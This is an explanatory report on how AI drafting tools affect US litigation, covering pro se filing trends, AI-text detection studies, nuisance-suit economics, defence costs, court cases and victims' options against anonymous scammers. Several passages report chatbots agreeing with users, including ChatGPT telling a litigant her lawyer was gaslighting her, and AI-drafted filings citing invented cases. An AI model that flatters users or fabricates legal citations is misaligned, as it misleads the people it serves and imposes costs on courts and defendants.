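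To test this, they ranked 86 categories of federal case by how often people had filed pro se before AI. They called the top 48 "simple", including civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and the other 38 "complex", including patents, insurance and product liability. The pro se share rose sharply in the simple categories and barely changed in the complex ones. The result holds when they move the dividing line.

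"Simple" is a slightly misleading label, since it describes what people used to do, not how hard the law is. Antitrust and racketeering suits count as simple. In about 94% of simple cases, the plaintiff has to start by writing a new account of what happened, compared with 70% of complex cases. In most of the rest, the plaintiff asks a judge to find a legal error in an existing record, such as an agency's refusal of disability benefits. A chatbot that can turn someone's account into a complaint is less obviously useful there.

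Georgetown Law offers another explanation for the same split, that richer people bring the complex cases. Patent holders and investors can afford lawyers whatever happens to the economy, while people with civil rights or foreclosure claims often can't. But the complex group also includes wage claims and Social Security appeals, whose plaintiffs are mostly not rich. If hardship explained the split, more of these plaintiffs should be filing without lawyers too. Cohen-Sasson found that the pro se share rose by only 0.6 percentage points in labor cases and fell by 2.3 points in Social Security cases, while it rose by 7.4 points in civil rights cases and by 8.3 points in a catch-all category for other federal statutes.

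Those two categories cover some of the law that federal agencies used to enforce. Georgetown Law notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or cut back 42 enforcement actions by October 2025, and that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation and lost 70% of its lawyers. People who once relied on an agency may now be suing for themselves. Fiscal 2025 had the largest one-year jump, about 10,000 cases, and a court lawyer in Minnesota dated a 50% rise there to around March 2025. But pro se filings in fiscal 2024 were already 36% above their long-run average, before any of these cuts. Weaker enforcement might therefore explain some of the last year's growth, but it can't explain the growth in the first two years.

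The increase was also widespread. In all but six states, pro se filings were higher in fiscal 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, which makes a local cause unlikely.

The oddest case is Vermont, where filings by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration agency to decide their delayed applications. Online groups had shared instructions for filing in Vermont, where the court is small and handles cases quickly. The writer of one Reddit guide had Microsoft Copilot draft the papers, then paid a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to check them.

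There is direct evidence that people used AI to bring suits in Vermont, and Shah and Levy regard the grievances as legitimate. People sued because of the agency's delays, learned how from the guides, and used AI for much of the writing. It would be hard to determine what share of the 1,121 cases is due to each factor. Leaving Vermont out lowers the national pro se share in fiscal 2024 by only half a percentage point.

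### Finding AI in the complaints

Filing counts don't show who used AI, so Shah and Levy also drew 200 federal complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. It flagged 1% of complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, the 18% figure has a margin of error of about 13% to 24%.

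The 1,600 filings include both lawyers' and pro se complaints, although Georgetown Law's critique describes them as filings by self-represented people. The sample leans towards lawyers because the public archive it came from depends on uploads by lawyers, journalists and researchers. Even if pro se plaintiffs had filed 22% of the 2026 complaints, they would account for only about 45 of the 200 sampled. Pangram flagged 36 of the 200, or 18%, and lawyers almost certainly wrote some of those. The 18% therefore measures AI use in federal complaints generally, and on its own it does little to explain why more people are suing without a lawyer.

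Georgetown Law also argues that detectors are unreliable because they flag too much writing by people whose first language isn't English and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. It adds that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not include legal writing. The single false alarm in 800 older complaints partly answers the point about legal writing. It doesn't settle the concern about non-native speakers, since lawyers wrote most of those complaints and the people at risk of a false alarm are immigrants writing for themselves. Missing paraphrased text would make the estimate too low. Misses were also the main error in *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written mathematics. In text taken from PDFs, Pangram 4 caught only about a third of AI proofs and flagged one human passage.

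Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 pro se complaints, all from the two fast-growing categories, on three features of style instead of using commercial detectors. The features were how much sentence length varies, how often words typical of AI appear, and how varied the vocabulary is. AI prose tends to have sentences of similar length and a wide vocabulary. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also score high, so Cohen-Sasson counts only the increase over that earlier rate. The share of high-scoring complaints rose by 13.9 percentage points among those people wrote freely and by 4.3 points among those on the courts' standard forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose.

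The paper reports that this rate closely tracks the number of ChatGPT users from quarter to quarter, but almost any two things that grew steadily from 2023 would correlate this way. The more persuasive evidence is that the three features appear together in the same complaint much more often than they used to.

*Detection Objection*, a Stanford paper from November 2026, was the first attempt to measure AI drafting in state trial courts. It examined complaints from four of those courts. According to *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, an account by Stanford HAI, the institute that ran the study, the share of examined Santa Clara County complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The account also reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and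 a lot of boilerplate, which makes AI drafting hard to detect.

The Stanford team started with nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found citations to invented cases, so AI had definitely been used. It then estimated what share of new complaints looked more like these than like human-written filings from before ChatGPT, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). This method probably underestimates AI use, because people who use AI carefully may write complaints that don't resemble the careless ones.

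| Study | Complaints | Period | Share with signs of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and Levy | Federal, mostly by lawyers | Early 2026 | 18.0% |
| Cohen-Sasson | Federal, pro se, not on a form, two categories | December 2022 to September 2025 | 13.9%, net of the earlier rate |
| Focal News on the Stanford study | Santa Clara, pro se | 2026 | 72% |
| Focal News on the Stanford study | Santa Clara, by lawyers | 2026 | About a third |

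The Santa Clara figure for self-represented people was 19% in 2024, so much of the gap between 13.9% and 72% may come from the difference in dates. The rest could come from differences in method or place. If about a third of lawyers' complaints have signs of AI and the share for all complaints is only a little over a third, lawyers must also have written most of the county's AI-assisted complaints.

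The gap between the Cohen-Sasson and Santa Clara rates affects how much of the federal growth AI could explain. If Cohen-Sasson's 13.9% holds for all pro se complaints, that is about 900 a quarter, compared with an increase of 2,271. Even if none of those plaintiffs would have sued without AI, they would account for only about 40% of the growth. At the Santa Clara rate, AI would have been used in about 28,000 of the 39,167 pro se plaintiffs' cases in fiscal 2025. The whole increase was about 19,500, so thousands of those plaintiffs would have sued anyway, and AI use would show little about why someone sued. The true rate for 2025 is probably somewhere in between.

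### What happens to the extra cases

The extra cases have created a lot more work. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the items in a court's log of each case, such as motions, replies, orders and hearing dates. In the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before AI. Most of the increase comes from the number of cases. The rest comes from more entries per case, which rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries also rose in cases with lawyers on both sides, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case. Among pro se cases, nearly all the extra activity per case is in the simple categories. These figures come from 54 of the 94 federal districts, which handle about 80% of pro se cases.

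The courts have kept up so far. The share of pro se cases that end within 180 days is about the same as before the pandemic, although the number of pro se cases has roughly doubled. Shah and Levy don't yet know how judges have managed this.

Results have hardly changed either. Among cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 60% before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and pro se parties won less than 1% in both periods. Georgetown Law sees the fall in losses and rise in settlements as an improvement. But a dismissal is usually a defeat too, and dismissals and losses together fell only from 79% to 76%.

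The new cases seem to have about the same mix of good and bad claims as those that already reached the courts, at least among cases that end quickly. Easier drafting makes both kinds of claim more worth filing, so the mix of new cases depends on how many of each kind people were holding back.

Defendants now face more of these suits in total. Judges dismiss over 2,500 quickly resolved pro se cases a quarter, up from about 1,200, and parties settle over 900, up from about 390. Some of the settled suits were sound and some were probably nuisance suits, but the data don't separate the two. A dismissal also doesn't prove that the plaintiff was in the wrong. A defence lawyer in Ohio told Law360 about a woman who filed five or six very long amended complaints, probably with AI's help. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case, but he thought she would have recovered something with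 a lawyer.

Cohen-Sasson compared complaints with and without signs of AI, all filed after ChatGPT's release. The AI-flagged complaints look more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others, though some of the citations may be to cases that don't exist. More of the flagged complaints came from people whose names hadn't appeared in the sample before (79.4% against 70.2%), so serial litigants are not the main users. Among complaints that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8% against 39.0%).

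The paper suggests three reasons. AI may be better at supplying legal language than at setting out the specific facts that federal judges look for. The effort of writing a complaint used to discourage people with weak cases, and AI has removed that effort. A lawyer might also have told them their case was weak, whereas chatbots tend to agree with their users.

Timing could explain part of the gap, however. The share of flagged complaints grew quarter by quarter, so flagged cases are newer on average. A newer case can only appear among the finished ones if it ended quickly, and early dismissal is the quickest way for a case to end. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that pending cases may distort the results. Shah and Levy's fixed 180-day window avoids this problem, but they did not sort their outcomes by AI use. The win rates don't help, because only 47 flagged cases ended in a judgment for either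 side, and plaintiffs won about three.

Even at face value, the gap is compatible with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes were stable. If about a sixth of complaints show signs of AI and judges dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only a little over one point. The increase would be larger if AI drafting became the norm and the gap persisted.

### Telling AI apart from the other causes

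Shah and Levy say they have not shown that AI caused the increase. Everyone with an internet connection got ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group without it to compare with. Tashea accepts that people are using AI to write complaints, but says nobody has yet answered the more important question of whether AI leads to lawsuits that "otherwise would not have come to court".

Counting the pro se complaints without signs of AI each year would help show how much of the growth AI caused. If that number stayed flat while AI-assisted complaints increased, most of the growth probably came from people who would not have sued without AI. If it fell sharply, people who used to write their own complaints have largely switched to AI, and something else is bringing in the new litigants. This count requires a detector that works on pro se legal writing, which the Stanford method tries to provide.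 Detection will get harder as models learn to write more like people.

Comparing places would also help. Cohen-Sasson flagged 33.3% of freely written complaints in the Tenth Circuit, a group of western and plains states, but only 14.9% in the Ninth, which includes California. If AI drives the growth, pro se filings should have risen faster in the Tenth after allowing for local debt and unemployment. Data from other countries could separate the effect of AI from that of the cuts in American enforcement. Courts could also ask plaintiffs, when they file, whether they used AI and whether they had looked for a lawyer first.

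It is unclear whether any of this applies to state courts. State civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360, but contract cases led the increase, and companies bring most of those. The main Stanford figures exclude debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), and they measure how people write complaints, not how many they file.

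Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts because the rules there are simpler and more people already go without a lawyer. But the effect could also be smaller, because AI helps most where the writing keeps people from suing, as it often does in federal court. A tenant who wants a $1,500 deposit back can already fill in a short small claims form, but she may not sue because she would have to take a day off work or because she doubts her landlord will ever pay.

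## What does a weak claim drafted with AI cost the person it is aimed at?

Federal judges dismiss most of the cases that people bring without lawyers, but by then the defendants have often paid to answer them. A defendant can also pay the plaintiff to drop the case. Either way, the amount a weak claim costs the defendant depends mainly on what it costs to answer.

### Why a bad case can be worth filing

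*A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) gives the standard explanation of nuisance suits. A plaintiff files a claim and offers to drop it for a set sum. The defendant can pay, ignore the claim or defend herself. If she ignores it, he wins the full amount claimed by default. If she defends herself, he either gives up or pays to take the case to trial. The model assumes that both sides know the costs and the odds and care only about money.

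In one example, filing costs the plaintiff $25, a defence costs the defendant $200, and going to trial would cost the plaintiff another $100. He has a 1% chance of winning $1,000, an expected award of $10, so he would never spend $100 on a trial, and the defendant knows it. He asks for $180 to settle. If she ignores him, she loses $1,000. If she defends herself, he gives up, but she has spent $200. She therefore pays the $180, and would pay any demand up to $200.

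The threat works because the defendant has to spend money before the plaintiff does. The plaintiff comes out ahead whenever filing costs less than both the defence and the sum in dispute. He may not even have to file, because a demand letter can get him a slightly smaller payment if the defendant can see that filing would be profitable for him.

People with good claims can use the same pressure. Rosenberg and Shavell also consider a plaintiff with a 70% chance of winning $300, who would have to spend $250 on a trial. Her expected award is only $210, so a trial would lose her money on average, but she can still get up to $200 in a settlement. A plaintiff who really would go to trial can ask for more, up to the cost of the defence plus the expected award.

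### What AI changes in the $1,500 dispute

Suppose that for the $1,500 claim with a 10% chance of success, the defendant's lawyer charges $600 to look into the claim and file an answer, and $900 for the rest of the case. The plaintiff's lawyer charges $300 for the complaint and $1,200 for the rest. AI drafts the complaint for $5 and the remaining papers for $15. These figures leave out court fees.

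| | Plaintiff with a lawyer | Plaintiff with AI drafting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the complaint | $300 | $5 |
| Cost of continuing after an answer | $1,200 | $15 |
| Expected award | $150 | $150 |
| Would he continue? | No | Yes |
| Defendant's cost to answer | $600 | $600 |
| Most she would pay to settle | $600 | $1,500 |

If the plaintiff uses a lawyer, continuing after the defendant answers would cost him $1,200 for an expected recovery of $150, so he drops the case. She would pay up to $600 to avoid having to answer. With AI, continuing costs him another $15, so he keeps going after she answers. Fighting to the end would cost her $1,650 on average, so she is better off paying everything he asks.

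The defendant's bills are the same in both columns. The plaintiff's saving on the complaint matters less than the saving on everything after it, because a plaintiff who can afford to continue can demand much more.

This depends on how the plaintiff values his time. If the evenings he would spend on the rest of the case are worth more than $135 to him, he gives up as before and his threat is worth $600 again. The worst opponents are therefore people who have a lot of time or put little value on it.

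*Nuisance Suits* (Rasmusen, 1996), a survey of the theory, explains that a plaintiff can also make the threat believable by paying for the legal work in advance. A company with a lawyer on a fixed salary can continue a weak case at little extra cost if the lawyer has no more valuable work to do. An individual with a monthly chatbot subscription is now in much the same position.

### When defendants refuse to pay

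A defendant that is sued often may fight a weak claim at a loss to deter the next plaintiff, and it can spread its costs across cases. In Rosenberg and Shavell's hypothetical example, a defendant facing 1,000 related suits prepares the common facts once for $20,000 and then spends $50 on each case. The average defence costs $70, so a plaintiff whose own costs are higher has no reason to file. Cheap drafting weakens this protection, because $20 for AI drafting plus California's $45 for a mailed small claim comes to $65, less than the $70 defence.

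Lawyers who defend companies also advise against paying automatically. Mohamed and Curran (2026), in *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure*, warn that doing so encourages repeat and copycat claims, often from the same person. Employers do seem to fight claims from people without lawyers, known as pro se claims. *The Rise of AI Assisted Pro Se Employment Litigation*, a briefing from another defence firm, Baker Donelson, gives Lex Machina's legal data on federal employment cases that ended between 2023 and 2025. Only 29% of the pro se cases settled, compared with 77% of those in which the plaintiff had a lawyer. Defendants won more than 40 pro se cases for each one they lost.

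Lawyers turn away weak cases, which explains part of the gap in settlements. But if employers routinely paid to avoid the cost of a defence, far more than 29% of the pro se cases should have settled. The 1985 model therefore seems to fit large employers poorly, although these figures would not include claims they settled before anyone filed a case.

Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, accepts that some or many nuisance suits may work because the defendant has to spend money before the plaintiff does. Bebchuk thinks this is unlikely to explain every nuisance suit, because a defendant often has to spend very little before the plaintiff has to spend something too. Uncertainty offers another explanation, since a defendant who can't tell whether the plaintiff would go to trial may make a modest offer in case he would. The more likely she thinks it is that he is bluffing,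 the less she offers. Bluffers therefore reduce the offers that people with sound claims receive, and more of the sound claims end up at trial. AI could lower offers by making weak claims easier to file, or raise them by removing the legal bill that used to make bluffers give up.

Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed letting a defendant bar settlement. A court would then refuse to enforce any settlement in the case, so no one would have a reason to sue just to get one. Sichelman, in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, objects that this would stop good claims too. The $300 claim is an example, because its owner can't afford a trial and could recover money only by settling. The rule also wouldn't deter the AI-assisted plaintiff in the $1,500 dispute, who is willing to go to trial.

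These models also assume that the plaintiff wants money and judges his chances correctly. Rasmusen points out that some people sue out of a grudge, and that others sincerely believe in a hopeless case. A lawyer working for a share of the award would usually turn them away, since he would expect to earn nothing. Baker Donelson reports that plaintiffs without lawyers now often demand hundreds of thousands of dollars, which it blames partly on chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. It also reports that cheap settlements are becoming harder to reach. An employer that can't reach one has to pay for the whole defence, however long it takes.

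The cheapest way for a defendant to end a weak claim is a motion to dismiss, which argues that the complaint fails even if the facts it alleges are true. Rosenberg and Shavell thought that a skilled plaintiff could write a complaint that would survive this motion, and the defendant would then have to gather evidence for summary judgment, which is expensive. AI makes complaints look more skilled, but Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed complaints with signs of AI somewhat more often than others, and earlier. Courts decided nearly half of the pro se employment cases in the Lex Machina data on procedural grounds alone. Early dismissal therefore limits the cost of many weak claims, but a lawyer still has to write the motion and answer whatever the plaintiff files in the meantime.

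### What defence lawyers report

The most quoted estimate, reported in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), comes from Kristin White, a partner at Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. She said that pro se cases, in which plaintiffs represent themselves, cost about 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim. The plaintiffs demand more money, file more motions and fight harder over documents. White is paid to defend such cases, and she only suspects that most of the plaintiffs use AI. She compares these cases with employment claims in general, most of which are brought by plaintiffs with lawyers, so her estimate doesn't show how much AI has raised the cost of defending a pro se case.

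For employers as a group, the number of cases probably matters more. Fisher Phillips counted 49% more pro se employment suits (those filed without a lawyer) in 2025 than in 2024. In federal courts, Lex Machina counted 2,052 such suits in 2021 and 4,388 in 2025, a rise from 9.7% to 16.5% of all federal employment cases. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw found that pro se suits under the Fair Housing Act rose 69% in the first nine months of 2025. Like the wider federal counts, these figures don't show who used AI or who would have sued anyway.

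Mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, have similar complaints. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that their attorneys see a wave of pro se suits with invented citations and arguments that courts have already rejected. This is evidence of a nuisance, but it doesn't measure the cost.

Costs rise by a much larger percentage in small disputes. One lawyer told Dupré, in *Absurd AI-Powered Lawsuits Are Causing Chaos in Courts, Attorneys Say*, that a dispute that would once have cost a client about $2,000 cost over $20,000 because the other side kept filing AI-generated motions. Another described a $5,000 matter that went past $70,000. Both lawyers spoke anonymously, and people tend to remember their worst cases, so these aren't typical figures. They may still be consistent with White's 10% to 15%, because reading and answering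 dozens of motions takes a similar amount of time whether the dispute is large or small. The extra $18,000 in the first dispute is about 60 hours at the average lawyer's rate, which would be a modest addition to a big employment case but is nine times the dispute's original budget.

Some of those hours are spent checking citations. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* quotes Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, who recalled a brief that "seemed to make a lot of sense" until she found that it cited cases that don't exist. A defence lawyer has to do the same checking, and bills for it.

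In one case, the law firm Arnold & Porter asked a federal court in California for more than $210,000 for the time it spent looking up invented citations and answering filings that the judge called "bad faith". The judge awarded just over $66,000, less than a third of that. Strom reports that the plaintiff, who claims the rights to web addresses such as "a.com", has appealed with a 456-page brief. The client may therefore have to pay to respond to the appeal before it receives any of the award.

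### An insurer with a $300,000 bill

Graciela Dela Torre had a long-term disability policy with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. Nippon stopped her benefits in 2021, she sued, and in January 2024 she settled, giving up all further claims in return for a payment. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he told her that she couldn't. According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, arguing among other things that they had pressured her into signing the settlement.

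She followed it with 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices. On 13 February 2025, about three weeks after the first motion, the judge refused to reopen the case and wrote that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Four weeks later she added Nippon to a new suit she had begun against two other companies. By March 2026 she had filed another 44 motions, demands and similar papers in that case, along with 14 requests for the court to accept certain facts as established. At least one filing cited a case that never existed.

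Nippon wants $300,000 from OpenAI to cover its losses, including legal fees, and the National Law Review reports that it is also asking for $10 million in punitive damages. Nippon counts nearly 90 filings, so the $300,000 works out at about $3,400 for each. A judge had upheld the settlement Nippon was defending within weeks, which ended the first dispute but did not prevent the second. No court has checked Nippon's claimed losses, but even half of $300,000 would be a lot to spend defending that settlement.

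OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Nippon's suit in May 2026. It argues that ChatGPT isn't a lawyer and does not practise law, and that Nippon should direct its complaint at users who misuse the program, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). It also argues that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent the law requires for helping someone abuse the courts. Nippon replied that OpenAI is responsible for its product and knew about the chats because it monitors them. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, points out that Nippon sued under an Illinois law about unlicensed individuals and left out a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services, which looks like a better fit. The case was still pending in October 2026, with no reported ruling on OpenAI's motion.

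If Nippon wins, other companies with large legal bills might also sue OpenAI. A win would be much less useful to someone who spent $3,000 fighting off a bad claim, because suing OpenAI would cost far more than that.

### An ex-wife in Minnesota

Donald Sauve sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge in federal court in Minnesota after another court had rejected an earlier challenge as frivolous. He wrote the first complaint by hand and asked for $275,000. The court dismissed it in less than a month because it had no power to hear the case. Three months later he filed again with help from ChatGPT and Claude. TechSpot, summarising a New York Times report, describes a neatly typed complaint and 50 additional filings, including a "case law synthesis". The court dismissed that complaint too, and Judge Patrick Schiltz ordered that the court would shred anything further Sauve sent.

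The same man sued first without AI and then with it, so the case gives a rough before-and-after comparison. He lost both times, but with AI he filed many more papers, and they looked better. TechSpot's account covers the clerks, who had to read and record every filing, but gives no costs for the people he sued. If the judge dismissed the suits before any answer was due, the defendants may have spent very little.

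The lawsuit did not burden the three defendants equally, however. A state usually pays to defend its judges, and a lawyer can answer a complaint herself. The ex-wife would have had to hire a lawyer or decide alone whether she could safely ignore a demand for $275,000. Because her ex-husband had also sued her lawyer, she might have needed a new one.

### Companies, small firms and individuals

A large company can often pass part of its legal costs to an insurer, and the rest is a small share of its revenue. It also has the usual advantages of a party that goes to court often. Nippon's $300,000 is a large legal bill for a dispute with one policyholder, but Nippon could afford to pay it and then hire lawyers to try to recover it from OpenAI.

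A small firm or association has fewer of these advantages. Dupré describes a Florida couple who owed their homeowners' association a few hundred dollars in late fees. They sued the association and used AI to file up to 12 documents a day, accusing it and its lawyers of racketeering. The court eventually dismissed the case permanently. A homeowners' association gets most of its money from its members, so the couple's neighbours probably paid for much of the defence. Waiving the fees early would have been far cheaper, but it would have shown other members how to avoid paying. Mohamed and Curran advise investigating each claim and refusing weak ones, which makes sense for a company that gets dozens of them, but a shop that gets one $1,500 demand in ten years would lose money by doing so.

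Individuals have no other cases to spread the cost over and nobody to deter. Sophia Ficarrotta, a lawyer in Washington State, represents victims of partner violence, whose opponents often use AI. She told Dupré that it triples the paperwork and that she has to bill her clients for reading it. Paying the other side to stop, the cheaper option in the model, makes little sense here because the money would go to the abuser, who could start again. In one of her cases, a court commissioner spent an evening reading 500 pages of irrelevant AI-generated filings.

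An AI-drafted case against a private person isn't always weak. Amr Abouelmagd used ChatGPT to write many of his motions in a child-custody dispute with his ex-wife, and neither of them had a lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) reports that he won an order from Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor in December 2025.

There is almost no systematic evidence about what individuals pay. The law firms that publish figures on pro se suits mostly represent employers, landlords and other businesses, so they count the cases those clients face. Accounts of private people come from a few lawyers who spoke to reporters, and those lawyers see only people who could find and pay a lawyer. Someone who answered a bad claim on her own may have lost several days' wages without anyone recording it. People who paid after receiving a demand letter never appear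 in court records.

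## Can a victim sue when the attack itself is automated?

The defendants described so far nearly always knew who was suing them. Victims of attacks outside court often don't know who is behind the call from a fake bank, the fake nude image or the web page of false accusations. The law usually gives them a claim, but they first have to work out whom to sue.

### Suing someone without a name

American courts generally let a plaintiff sue "John Doe" and fill in the name later. To find the name, she needs the platform's or bank's records on the account, which she can request with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents. Subpoenas normally have to wait until the defendant has received the lawsuit. An unidentified defendant can't receive it, so she first asks a judge for permission to send the subpoena early. The platform may have only an email address and the internet address the person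 connected from, in which case she needs a second subpoena to ask the internet provider whose connection it was.

Suppose a victim has lost $20,699, the average loss per complaint to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). She would probably have to sue in state court, because the sum is under the $75,000 federal minimum and she can't show which state an unknown attacker lives in. The costs below use California's court fees and the average lawyer's rate of $292 an hour. The hours for each step and the cost of serving court papers are guesses.

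| Step | Rough cost | Where it tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File against John Doe | $1,538 | The platform deletes its records before she asks for them |
| Get a subpoena for the platform's records | $1,228 | The judge refuses, or the account has a false name |
| Identify the account holder | $584 | The connection leads to a stolen identity or a foreign provider |
| Establish jurisdiction | $584 | The person lives abroad or has no link to the state |
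| Serve the papers | $100 | There is no address, or service abroad takes months |
| Win | $876 | Rarely a problem, since most such defendants never answer |
| Collect | $100 plus the sheriff's charges | The money has gone |

The suit costs about $5,000 in total if nobody contests anything, so it is worth bringing only if she has at least a 24% chance of being paid. Suppose she has an even chance of succeeding at each of the four hardest steps: getting useful records, tracing them to a person, bringing that person before the court and finding money to seize. Her overall chance is then one in 16, and the claim is worth about $1,300.

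If AI did all the legal work for $20, her costs would fall to $650 and she would need only a 3% chance, so the suit would be worth trying at one in 16. For a $1,500 loss, she would still need a 34% chance. But cheaper legal work wouldn't make the attacker easier to find. According to the FBI, organised groups based in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, which made up about a third of all losses reported to it in 2025. The chance of collecting from one of these groups through an American court could easily be below one in 1,000, which would make a $20,699 claim worth about $20.

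Tracing the money can also lead to the wrong person. In March 2025, a Missouri home buyer received an email impersonating a title company and wired over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner was the victim of another scam and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

Defamation plaintiffs face an extra obstacle because the right to free speech covers anonymous speakers. Since *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey decision, many state courts have asked plaintiffs for some evidence that their claims are sound before unmasking the writer. This protects honest critics but adds work for people with good claims.

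The attacker pays for none of this. The FBI notes that AI lets investment scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target. If reaching a target cost 10 cents and one in 10,000 lost the average sum of $20,699, the scammer would spend $1,000 per victim. Even if every victim sued and one in 16 collected in full, he would lose about 6% of his takings.

### The DEFIANCE Act

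Suing is more realistic when the victim knows or can guess who did it, as often happens when a former partner or classmate shares an intimate image. Since 2022, federal law has let people sue over real intimate images shared without their consent. The DEFIANCE Act would extend this right to sexually explicit deepfakes, images that falsely show a real person.

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, but the House has not voted on it. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), the bill would let a victim sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexually explicit deepfake of her without her consent, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it. She would have ten years to sue and could ask to use a pseudonym. The award would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

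A one-in-16 chance of a fixed $150,000 award is worth $9,375, well above the cost of the suit. But the victim still has to identify the person responsible, and a classmate is unlikely to have $150,000.

Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a House vote on the DEFIANCE Act, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before this Congress adjourns.

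### What victims lose and what they get back

The FBI received about 1,009,000 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% in a year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports with losses of $15.9 billion, also a record and up about 25%, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). The two totals can't be added together because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies.

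In 2025, the FBI separately counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI losses, while total losses to investment scams were more than $8 billion. The FBI says the difference between these two figures shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That is probably true, but the difference would look the same if most of the scams didn't use AI, so AI's real share of losses could be far above 4% or fairly close to it.

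Many victims never report their losses. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates that total losses are about seven times the FBI's figure, with $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Its AI estimate is also about seven times the FBI's, so it isn't independent evidence of AI's share of losses.

Most of the money that American officials recover comes from stopping a bank transfer before the thief can move it on. A team at the FBI asks the receiving bank to freeze the account, and the victim should ask her own bank to recall the payment at the same time. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a rate of 61% for transfers within the United States, which implies about 52% for transfers abroad.

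In one case, home buyers wired over $449,000 to an impostor posing as their attorneys. Their real attorneys tried to contact the receiving bank without success. When the FBI asked, the bank confirmed that it was holding the full amount.

This route mainly helps people who lose a lot in a single transfer and notice quickly. The 3,900 cases averaged about $298,000 each and made up 0.4% of all complaints. People aged 60 and over reported 37% of all losses, but only 5% of the frozen money was theirs. Over half of the losses involved cryptocurrency, where there is often no receiving bank to call. Frozen money must still be returned to its owner, and the FBI's figures don't show how much is.

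Refunds from agencies are much smaller than the losses. The FTC has won more than $80 million for consumers since its rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies took effect in 2024, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026). People reported losing $798 million to government impersonators in 2025 alone.

Neither agency's totals include what victims win by suing, which is probably very little, or credit card disputes, which may well help more people. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that credit cards were the most common method of payment in fraud reports, while bank payments and cryptocurrency accounted for the largest losses.

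Fraudsters also exploit victims' need to find their attacker by posing as law firms or officials and offering to recover stolen money for a fee. The FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025, with losses of about $1.4 billion, according to ASIS International. If that figure excludes the original thefts, the recovery scammers took twice as much as the FBI froze.

In October 2026, a federal court temporarily halted the activities of Digital Forensics at the request of the FTC (2026). The agency alleges that the company misled victims of sexual extortion into believing it would identify the criminals and end the threats. The company took in $60 million and sold packages for up to $20,000, according to Radar Digital's *FTC accuses Digital Forensics of US$ 60 million fraud* (2026).

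### When the platform can be sued

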